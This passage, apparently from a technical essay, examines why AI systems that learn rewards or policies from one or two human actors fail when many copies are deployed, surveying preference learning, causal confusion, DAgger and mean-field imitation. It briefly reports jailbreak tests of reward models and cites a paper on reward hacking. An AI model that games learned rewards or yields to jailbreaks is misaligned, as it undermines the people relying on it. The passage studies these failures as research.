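A learner that infers rewards has both problems. The fish stock collapses only when many people fish, so adding people changes the environment's *transition function*, which gives the probability of each result of an act. Skalse and colleagues show that optimal behaviour does not constrain the reward for results that cannot occur in the environment where it was observed. With two users the stock never collapses, so the learner could give a collapse a reward of −100 or +100, and the recorded fishing would be optimal either way.

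Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can reduce this ambiguity. For demonstrations from a single environment, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the transition function changes even slightly, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows. The proof covers three standard models of how people choose. It allows rewards to depend on the result of an act as well as on the act itself, which seems right for a lake where the same cast can have very different results.

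### Constant features and varying counts

The proof also applies to other features that stayed constant across the recordings, so someone might object that it shows too much. For example, all the recordings on the lake took place under Earth's gravity, so they cannot rule out that the hook is permissible only under Earth's gravity. That gap is harmless here because the copies will fish under the same gravity as John. It would matter for a robot that learned to pour drinks on Earth and was then used on a space station. A constant feature causes trouble when deployment changes it and the right action depends on it. Actor count can meet both conditions, since an operator can raise it from two to thousands in an afternoon, and on the lake the survival of the fish depends on it.

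The number of actors does sometimes vary in human behaviour, as the records of emptied fisheries show. The proof allows for this, since its conclusion applies only outside the observed range. Records covering one to 500 boats leave open what happens with 5,000 only if the fishery was still healthy at 500, or if the activity is one where larger numbers can make a wrong act permissible again.

Variation within a narrow range can still mislead, though, because in threshold problems the outcomes below the threshold show little sign of the harm above it. In the invented figures for the lake, total utility is 1 with one user of the hook and 2 with two. A learner that saw both cases and assumed the trend continued would expect a total of 10 with ten users, but the total is −200.

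## Can methods that detect hidden context find a number that never changes?

The proof dealt with recordings of behaviour, but developers also train systems on people's judgments. An annotator might watch two clips from the lake, one of a vacationer casting with the new hook and one of her using an old one, and say which is better. The annotator's answer may depend on things the clips don't show, such as how many other people are using the hook. Researchers have built methods that detect missing information of this kind. If one of them could detect that the actor count was missing, the operator could use it to learn of the problem before a thousand copies of the system went fishing, even if the method couldn't supply the rule.

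### Learning from comparisons

*Preference learning* turns people's choices between pairs of options into scores. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which each option a has a utility u(a) and the probability that someone chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Two options with equal utility each win half the time. An option wins 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train chatbots, developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get high scores.

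The formula includes only the two options, so Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, which could be the annotator's identity, the criterion she applied, or the day of the week. In their opening example, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who needed the grants.

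A learner without access to z has data only on how often each option wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores it learns rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against an option chosen at random, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. Their proofs include a small example, which is easiest to follow with ten annotators.

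| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to six annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to three annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to one annotator | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Option A has the highest average utility, and six of the ten annotators prefer it to B. But nine annotators prefer B to C, while only six prefer A to C, so B gets the highest Borda count. How much people like an option doesn't affect the counts, which would be the same if the six annotators valued A at 4 instead of 10.

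This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real models are trained on only a few comparisons and have to generalize from them, so their rankings just approximate the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Half of each population chooses B, so the comparisons look the same, even though B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a similar case, in which the comparisons suggest that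 people are indifferent even though one option has the highest average reward.

The likelihood argument about the lake has the same form, because two different answers make the data equally probable. In these examples, though, the annotators disagree, and a learner can at least detect that.

### Measuring disagreement

*Distributional preference learning* gives each option a distribution over possible utilities instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two variants. The mean-and-variance variant gives each option a bell curve, and the categorical variant gives each of ten evenly spaced utilities a probability. Training adjusts these distributions to make a random draw from the chosen option's distribution likely to exceed one from the rejected option's. If some annotators love an option and others reject it, narrow distributions fit the choices badly, so training widens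 them.

A measure called r² summarizes the result for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the options' means / (variance of the means + average variance within options).

If r² is 1, the options account for all the variation in utility. The lower r² is, the more of that variation the method attributes to hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in 2023 on an Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot responses. Annotators had judged one part of the dataset by which response was more helpful and the other by which was more harmless. Even with the criterion left out, it could be inferred from the prompts, because most of those in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour. To make the criterion hidden context, the researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

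The mean-and-variance variant had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop is the evidence of hidden context. An r² of 0.53 means little by itself, since the categorical variant had the same value on the harmlessness data alone and 0.41 on the combined data.

The researchers also tested the scores on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The categorical variant initially did so in 32.1% of cases, but the rate fell to 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution (the 1st percentile). Harmful responses that were also helpful had wide distributions, so this risk-averse method lowered their scores. Accuracy at judging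 helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

These experiments used a small version of Llama 2, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses this approach. It outputs a distribution that more often has several peaks when human raters disagree more.

### Holding the hidden variable constant

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their method on an artificial problem with a known right answer. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An option a below 0.8 has utility u(a, z) = a. An option of 0.8 or more has utility 2a when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0.

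The options could be routes home. Options below 0.8 are main roads, which are just as good no matter how many drivers use them. The rest are back lanes, which are very fast when few drivers use them (z = 1) and jammed when thousands do (z = 0).

The method worked on this problem. It produced wide distributions for the options above 0.8, where z matters, and the ordinary scores closely followed the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test the case where z is always 1 in training, but their definitions imply that the outcome would change.

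| | z is 0 or 1 in training | z is always 1 in training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who prefer 1 to 0.79 | 50% | 100% |
| Borda count of option 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Borda count of option 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Option with the highest score | Just under 0.8 | 1 |
| Spread caused by z above 0.8 | Wide | None |
| Value of the chosen option when z = 0 | Nearly 0.8 | 0 |

With z fixed at 1, a higher number is always better, so every annotator prefers the higher of any two options and the comparisons are perfectly consistent. The distributions that fit them best are as narrow as the training method allows, which pushes r² towards 1, higher than it was on any of the real data. The learner chooses option 1. If z is 0 when the system is used, that option is worth nothing, while another available option is worth nearly 0.8.

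Risk aversion doesn't help, because the 1st percentile of a distribution with no spread is the same as its mean. A better estimate wouldn't help either, because distributional preference learning is designed to estimate how an option's utility varies with z in the training data, and here the utility doesn't vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the method isn't meant to measure uncertainty that comes from limited data. The drivers' ratings of the back lanes are accurate, but only for when the lanes are nearly empty.

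Ordinary preference learning can miss the hidden variable even when it varies slightly. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that once one context's share of the data passes a certain threshold, the learned ranking is exactly the ranking in that context. By their formula, a share above 95% is always enough when there are 20 options. Distributional preference learning could still detect the remaining few percent. But if a bad outcome occurs in fewer than one comparison in a hundred, even a perfect estimate of the distribution would place it below the 1st percentile, where it doesn't affect the risk-averse score.

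### When annotators imagine different numbers

The method can still help if annotators assume different counts. Suppose 70% of them assume that the vacationer in the clip is the only one using the new hook, and 30% assume that everyone on the lake is using it. If the first group prefers the clip with the new hook and the second group prefers the other, the comparisons split 70–30. With enough comparisons against clips that everyone judges alike, the method can trace the disagreement to the hook and assign wide distributions to clips that show it. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers examine such options before releasing a system. A designer who did so might realize that nobody had told the annotators how many people were fishing.

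But the wide distributions wouldn't show why the annotators disagreed. Many of Levine and colleagues' participants disagreed about John even though they had read the same numbers, and a 70–30 split caused by different moral views would look like one caused by different assumptions. The designer would have to ask the annotators what they had assumed. There would also be no split unless some annotators imagined more users than the lake can support, and annotators who judged only the person in front of them would all be assuming a count of one.

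### Newer methods

Researchers have since developed many other ways to deal with hidden context. None of the 2025 and 2026 methods discussed here can learn the effect of a variable that stays constant in the training data, though a few could show that the effect is unknown.

Many of these methods sort people by their disagreements. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains a set of policies, without group labels, so that each group of annotators has one that suits it. It defines a group as annotators who rank everything identically. If a constant count is the only hidden context, all the annotators are in the same group. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a few of a new person's choices to estimate what that person wants. This can capture differences between people, but the count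 on the lake is the same for everyone.

Lin and Brown assume that annotators with different goals share safety principles, and their method carries the principles they agree on over to new tasks. This is sensible for a rule such as "don't drive into a wall". But people who had only seen one or two users of the hook might all agree that using it is fine, and nothing in the method would show that this might not hold for a thousand users.

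Another approach is to tell the model the context. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) separates working out the context from judging the options within it, and shows that the total error is at most the sum of the two steps' errors. On the lake, these errors correspond to count ignorance and rule ignorance, so telling the model the count removes only the first. Models also fail to make full use of the context they are given. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested reward models on cases chosen so that a user's values and preferred style were enough to determine the right response. Even with all of that information, the models picked the right response at most 75% of the time.

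Even when a model knows the context, it can do poorly if it has never seen that context combined with a certain kind of case. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained three reward models on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data and told them which criterion each annotator was applying. In one version of the training data, annotators judged ordinary requests only for helpfulness and provocative prompts only for harmlessness. All three models then scored just under 55% on the opposite pairings, such as the helpfulness of responses to provocative prompts, where guessing would score about 50%. Their accuracy improved as the training data included more of the missing pairings.

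Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the failure to a lack of overlap (epidemiologists call overlap "positivity"). The lake is a harder case, because their training data included both criteria and both kinds of prompt and lacked only certain combinations, whereas recordings from the lake contain no high counts at all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also note that data from several different environments can sometimes make up for a lack of overlap.

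Methods that use several environments can have the opposite problem and discard a count that does vary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to separate the features that really affect people's judgments from misleading ones. Its proof requires enough variation between environments, which a constant count doesn't provide. It also assumes that environments differ only in the misleading features. If two people used the hook at one lake and ten used it at another, a learner built on that assumption would discard the count as misleading.

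### Asking about the missing number

Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so a comparison between two clips depends only on how their features differ. If the count is 1 in both clips, its weight is multiplied by 1 − 1 = 0, and any weight fits. Under this assumption, a comparison can reveal the effect of the count only if the count differs between the clips. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, find that comparisons from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, just as demonstrations can, and propose choosing several environments that each reveal something different.

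A system could also ask people about whatever their teaching left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns to carry coffee from someone who pays little attention to how close the cup comes to her. The robot detects that her demonstrations are unreliable on this point, shows her two paths at different distances from her, and asks which she prefers. In simulations with few questions, this method outperformed a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8%. The equivalent question on the lake would compare one person using the hook with a thousand people using it.

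The robot can ask that question only if the count is on its list of features, and Merker and colleagues assume that such a list already exists. Their method also uses a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant to the task, and gives those features starting weights near zero. If the language model were given only a description of one person fishing, it might well class the number of other people fishing as irrelevant.

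### Detecting ignorance instead of disagreement

Distributional preference learning is designed to detect disagreement between people, but a system could also check for disagreement between models trained on the same data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both. It treats disagreement between annotators as a sign that the goal is ambiguous, and disagreement between models as a sign that there is too little data.

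The program that scored the hook as b + v × n shows when this could work. When b and v both started at zero, its score for a thousand users was 1,001. If b starts at 1.3 and v at −1.3 instead, the same training ends at b = 2.3 and v = −0.3, and the score for a thousand users is −297.7. Both programs give the same score when one person uses the hook, but an operator who ran both would see that the data didn't determine the score for a thousand.

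This warning depends on the starting values being far enough apart. If b and v both start within 0.01 of zero, every program ends with a v between 0.99 and 1.01 and gives a thousand users a score between about 991 and 1,011. All of the programs would then recommend the hook. If the count isn't an input, none of the programs can respond to it, so changing it can't make their results differ.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) presents a method that considers every reward function consistent with the feedback and selects the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose an operator must send 20 copies to the lake, either all with the new hook or all without it, and both "no limit" and "limit of seven" fit the data. With the invented figures from the lake, leaving the hook at home gives up a gain of 20 if there is no limit,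 and using it causes a loss of 200 if the limit is seven. Under this method, the operator therefore leaves the hook at home.

Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 20, the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. It would show the operator a gap in the data, even though the same data could produce an r² close to 1. But the calculation works only if someone thinks to include a rule with a limit and to estimate the loss from a collapse, because the comparisons contain no evidence of either.

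## Is this the same failure as causal confusion in imitation learning?

A system that learned from one or two users of the hook would pass every test on the filmed lake but fail once a thousand copies of it were fishing. This looks much like *causal confusion*, a failure known to researchers who train cars and robots by imitation, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. Causal confusion has several remedies, so an operator might reasonably hope that one of them would work on the lake.

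### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings, one from images that show the road and the dashboard, and the other from the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well in training, but only the one trained with the dashboard covered drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

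Such a bad rule can still score well. In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, a driver sees a pedestrian and brakes for 50 frames in a row. In each frame, the light shows whether she was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.8% of the time. On the road it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on.

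De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five standard tasks. These were driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged simulated robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's inputs, which in the Atari games meant printing it as a number on the screen. All the policies predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action played worse even though it predicted the demonstrations more accurately.

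De Haan and colleagues also cite driving tests that Wang and colleagues ran in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove little more than half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can imitate with any combination of its inputs switched off. With k inputs there are 2ᵏ combinations, and each gives a policy based on a different guess about what the demonstrator responds to. They then choose between the policies either by asking the demonstrator what she would do in the situations where the policies disagree most, or by running policies to see which earn the most reward.

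Running candidates worked better than asking the expert, which helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. On MountainCar and Hopper, running candidates recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts, and on Pong and UpNDown it matched a learner that had never received the misleading number. Both methods need inputs that separate causes from distractions. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the results got worse.

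### The dispute over covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* and attribute the failures to *covariate shift*, a change in how often a learner meets different situations. A driving policy's actions affect its next inputs. If it brakes by mistake, the brake light comes on, and the policy keeps braking. The demonstrator rarely or never got into that situation, so the recordings show little about how to get out of it.

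Spencer and colleagues point out that in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the recordings contained every variable that influenced the demonstrator. Plain imitation then finds the right policy, given unlimited data that cover every situation and a model flexible enough to express the demonstrator's rule. In the invented recording, a rule that responds to the pedestrian gets all 1,000 frames right, while the rule that responds to the light gets 998. With enough recordings, the frames that the light rule gets wrong add up to strong evidence against it. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain imitation did very well on common benchmarks when they didn't restrict the model.

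They concede that imitation can fail even with unlimited data if something missing from the recordings affects both the situation and the demonstrator's action. Whether the brake light is such a case depends on how the example is described. In de Haan and colleagues' version, the camera shows the pedestrian, whereas *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

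Later theory is more favorable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study learners whose models can express the expert's policy and prove that, without further assumptions about the possible policies, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on plain imitation with log loss, a common training objective. They still think the instabilities reported by de Haan and others probably occur in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

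The lake case falls outside this dispute because even a perfect imitator fails there. In these analyses, a learner that makes no copying errors meets the same situations as the demonstrator and does equally well. One perfect copy of John would be as harmless as John, but a thousand would put the lake in a state that John never faced, even if none of them made a mistake. Spencer and colleagues measure covariate shift by dividing how often the learner meets a situation by how often the demonstrator did. The divisor is zero for a lake with a thousand users, because John never encountered one.

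### Two causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graphs for the two examples are short:

- Car: pedestrian → driver brakes → light comes on
- Lake: actor count → hook is permissible or not → vacationer casts or refrains

The confused learner in the car example adds a false arrow from the light to the braking and neglects the real one from the pedestrian. The recordings contain evidence for the right graph in the few frames where the light and the braking don't coincide. The learner in the lake example leaves out the arrow from the actor count, but it doesn't mistake any other input for a cause. Because the count is always one, the graphs with and without that arrow predict the same recordings, so collecting more such recordings would not show which graph is right.

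Both learners do well on unseen recordings of the same kind, so the usual test for overfitting reveals neither error. The failures appear in use, when the policy's own actions start to control the light in the car, or when the operator changes the count by starting more copies on the lake.

The video game CoinRun is a closer parallel to the lake. As *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains, the coin the player must collect is always on the right, so a trained agent can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. More levels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the two goals, but the game's designer can easily move the coin.

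### Causes missing from the recordings

Researchers have also studied demonstrators who respond to information the learner never receives. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of car horns and screeching tyres, which human drivers hear but a car with only cameras misses. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses drone recordings of motorway traffic, which capture the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind also watches. In the paper's numerical version, the driver always earns a reward of 1. To a learner that cannot see the tail light, her choices look like coin tosses, and copying their frequencies exactly earns it only 0.5 on average.

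Zhang and colleagues prove a test for when imitation can succeed. The test takes the causal graph, deletes the arrows that lead out of the action, and checks whether some set of recorded variables blocks every remaining connection between the action and the reward. If one does, a learner that copies how the action depends on those variables will do as well as the demonstrator. If none does, the graph alone cannot guarantee success. The drone's recordings fail the test because the tail light influences both the driver's action and her reward, and nothing in the recordings blocks that connection.

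Suppose the actor count is the only thing missing from the recordings of the lake. The recordings pass the test, because a count that never changes cannot create a connection between the cast and the outcome, so we can leave it out of the graph. But passing correctly guarantees only that a copy of John will do as well as John on the same lake with the same number of users.

Hidden causes can also change between training and use. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), an ant-like robot learns to cross a maze from an expert that knows which way it is facing. The learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The compass helps predict the expert's turns as long as the wind blows as it did in the recordings. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass walks into walls. On a set of such tasks, methods that used every input had success rates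 near zero, while two new methods that ignored misleading inputs reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. Ignoring the compass works because the robot's position and movements tell it enough to navigate. Nothing equivalent works for the lake, since the right action depends on the count itself.

The closest formal match is in Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. When their learner is in use, it can observe a context that the expert's recordings leave out, much as an operator can log the number of copies even though the camera never recorded the number of users. They note that if a context arises in use but never arose in the recordings, the recordings cannot identify what the expert would do in it. Epidemiologists know this problem as a lack of overlap. Tennenholtz and colleagues treat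 the point as obvious and assume for the rest of their analysis that every context in use also occurred in the recordings.

Even then, imitation can fail if some contexts become more common. When the context affects rewards but not what happens next, two policies can fit the recordings equally well even though one is the best possible and the other the worst. Imitation can succeed when the context affects only what happens next. The lake is more like this case, because the number of users affects the fish stock rather than the value of a fish. But this helps only if some recordings come from summers with many users.

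A learner can sometimes work out a hidden context while acting. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this on a game with five levers, one of which is correct in each round. The expert knows which lever is correct, but the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. In some settings, a learner trained only on recordings of the expert picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, because it treated its own first choice as if the expert had made it. It was right a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 pulls. A learner that practised in the game did as well as the expert, except when the feedback was pure noise and no method could work.

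A copy on the lake could similarly try to infer the number of users from its catches, but it would still have no demonstration of what to do when there are that many users.

| Example | What the right action depends on | Is it in the recordings? | Does it vary there? | What new data would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake light | Pedestrian | Yes | Yes | More moments when braking starts or stops |
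| Drone | Tail light | No | Yes | The state of the tail light |
| CoinRun | Position of the coin | Yes | No | Coins in other places |
| Hook | Actor count | Usually not | No, or only from one to two | Higher counts, and a record of them |

### Confusion in learned rewards

Systems that learn rewards from comparisons can make the same mistake. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to reach a target, feed a patient and scratch an itch. They used each task's true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons with 93% to 98% accuracy, but robots trained on them succeeded in only 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching. Robots trained on the true rewards succeeded in 83%, 99% and 97%. The learned rewards also scored the failing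 behaviour above the successful behaviour.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer. The learned reward therefore kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, and the robot pushed it behind the patient's head. The scoring program that gave the hook 1,001 points for a thousand users made a similar error by extending a trend to conditions where nobody had tested it.

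Tien and colleagues also left the food out of the learned reward's inputs, which cut the feeding robot's success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so the robot still had enough information to feed. The learned reward failed because it lacked a cause of the preferences. In the lake example, giving the learner the number of people acting would not be enough, because that number would be the same in every comparison.

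### Trying the remedies on the lake

Most recent remedies make a learner rely less on a misleading feature. In a test from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot pulls a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book is stacked above it. Each motion appeared more often with one background colour, so the robot could choose a motion by colour instead. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations that caused failures, and a robot trained on a rebalanced dataset succeeded 84% of the time. Rebalancing works because each motion also appears, less often, with the other colour. It can't help with the lake recordings, because they contain no high counts to weight more heavily.

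*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) deals with robots that should follow spoken or written instructions but instead respond to cues such as the viewpoint or background. Its training method discourages the use of those cues and often eliminates the problem. On the lake, though, it could teach the policy to ignore the number of users, like the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*.

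*GABRIL* (2025) directs a learner's attention using records of where people look. This could help a little, since a vacationer who glances at the other boats before every cast may be checking how many people are using the hook. Her glances would suggest that the count matters, but they wouldn't show the number at which she would stop.

Another approach is to learn the causal graph. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) searches for the relevant features while training the policy, because an image can have too many features for a program to try every combination. Each image input in the paper contains 153,600 numbers. On the lake, the search would be easy if the count were one of the inputs, but nothing in the data would lead the search to keep the count.

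De Haan and colleagues' remedies face the same difficulty. One candidate policy for the hook might use the count and another might ignore it. While a single copy is fishing, both policies cast, so they give no disagreement to ask the expert about, and they earn the same reward. With a thousand copies running, the rewards would show that something was wrong. But if the policy that used the count were the program that scored the hook higher for every extra user, both policies would destroy the fish, so neither would be a good choice.

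### Correcting one copy at a time

The best-known way to correct a learner while it acts is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It first trains a policy to imitate recordings of an expert. The policy then acts, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

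DAgger addresses compounding mistakes. A learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can average up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound. With DAgger, the total grows roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors.

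On the lake, a copy trained with DAgger would learn what to do after it had drifted into the reeds or tangled its line. Each time, the expert would see one boat with one hook and approve the cast. There would still be only one boat in the last round, because a copy's mistakes can change where it goes but not how many other copies are running. Ross and colleagues guarantee good performance in the situations that the policy itself produces, which here means one copy fishing alone. A thousand copies fishing together produce different situations, which require separate bounds for whole populations of imitators.

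The operator could instead run DAgger with a thousand copies at once, which would change the variable that matters, the number of users. On a real lake, the first round would kill the fish. A simulated lake would avoid this, but it would work only if its builder already knew how many users the stock could support. The expert would also need to see all the boats together rather than one at a time.

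## What happens when a whole population imitates the same behaviour?

Bounds of this kind exist for *mean-field games*, which model a very large number of similar agents. Tracking how each of several thousand agents affects every other one is impractical, so a mean-field game follows a single typical agent, who responds to the distribution of the rest, meaning the share of them in each place or condition. Huang, Malhamé and Caines introduced these models in 2006, and Lasry and Lions did so independently in 2007. These games treat the number of agents as infinite, so no agent can change the distribution alone. This is a reasonable approximation for large crowds, because one person makes up 5% of a group of 20 but only 0.01% of a group of 10,000.

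### The beach bar

A common example is a beach with a popular bar. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, use a version in which the beach is a loop of 20 positions. At each step, a holidaymaker moves one position left or right, or stays put. Holidaymakers like to be near the bar, dislike crowds, and slightly dislike walking. But if more than 10% of them are at the bar, they all lose interest in it until the crowd thins.

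The best place to go therefore depends on where everyone else goes. With a medium crowding penalty, someone standing among half the population scores about 2.3 points less per step than they would if everyone were spread evenly along the beach.

Let V(π′, π) be the average total reward of one agent who follows policy π′ while everyone else follows policy π. A policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can gain by being the only one to abandon it. *Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

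E(π) = max V(π′, π) − V(π, π),

where the maximum is over every policy π′ that the one agent could choose. If everybody's policy is to crowd into the bar, a holidaymaker who stays on a quiet stretch of sand does better than the rest, and E(π) is the most that such a person could gain. At equilibrium it is zero.

### When the crowd affects what happens next

Suppose a population of experts has reached an equilibrium, and a learner trains a policy on recordings of them. In *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games*, Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) ask how far from equilibrium the population would be if everyone in it used the learned policy. They find that the answer depends on whether the crowd affects only the agents' rewards or also the *dynamics*, meaning what an agent's actions lead to. A crowd affects rewards when a packed bar is less pleasant. It also affects the dynamics when it is so dense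 that someone who sets off for the bar never gets there.

If the crowd affects only rewards, imitation is about as hard as for a single agent. The exploitability of the learned policy grows at most quadratically with the number of steps, like the bound on a lone imitator's compounding mistakes. If the crowd affects the dynamics, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ramponi and colleagues do not claim that this bound is tight, and they know of no lower bound showing that the difficulty is unavoidable.

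A small game with a good state and a bad state illustrates the problem. Everyone starts in the good state. An agent in the bad state loses 1 point per step and can never leave. In the good state, an agent can act carefully or carelessly, and a careless action leads straight to the bad state. A careful action is completely safe as long as everyone is in the good state, but it becomes riskier as others fall into the bad one. In one setting of the game, if 30% of the population is in the bad state, a careful action fails 30% of the time. The experts are always careful, so none of them ever falls.

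Now take an imitator that acts carelessly 1% of the time. Among experts, it has a 0.99ⁿ chance of still being in the good state after n steps. In a population made up of such imitators, let q be the share still in the good state. To stay there for another step, an imitator has to act carefully, which has a probability of 0.99, and its careful action has to succeed, which has a probability of q. The share after the next step is therefore 0.99q². Working through the steps gives these results:

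| Steps taken | Chance that a lone imitator among experts is in the bad state | Share of a population of imitators in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 26.8% |
| 7 | 6.8% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |

The imitators are equally accurate in both columns, but in the population, each one that falls makes careful actions riskier for the others. In a test of one imitator among experts, the policy would seem nearly harmless.

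### Two bounds

Lambrecht and Laurière extend this work to crowds subject to *common noise*, random shocks that affect many agents at once. On the beach, a shifting shadow might drive everyone away from one spot. Nobody can predict where the crowd will be, so the experts have to watch it and respond. They examine separately how one imitator performs among experts and how close a population of imitators comes to an equilibrium.

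The answers to both questions depend on the imitation error, δ. In any situation, the gap between the imitator and the expert is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each action. This gap is averaged over the situations that experts meet at each step, and δ is the largest of these averages. If an expert always walks towards the bar, and the imitator does so 99% of the time but stands still 1% of the time, the probabilities of walking and standing still each differ by 0.01, so δ is 0.02.

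For one imitator among experts, Theorem 3.5 states that its average total reward differs from an expert's by at most

r_max × H² × δ.

For a population of imitators, Theorem 3.1 states that the exploitability of their policy is at most

δ × [r_max H² + 2 × (1 + L_P + L_E)^H / (L_P + L_E)² × (L_r + r_max(L_E + 1))].

The other symbols are:

- H, the horizon, is the number of steps in the game.
- r_max is the largest reward or penalty that an agent can get in one step while the population behaves as the experts do.
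- L_r limits how much an agent's reward can change when the distribution of the population changes by a given amount.
- L_P is the corresponding limit for the dynamics.
- L_E is the corresponding limit for policies, so it describes how strongly agents react to the crowd.

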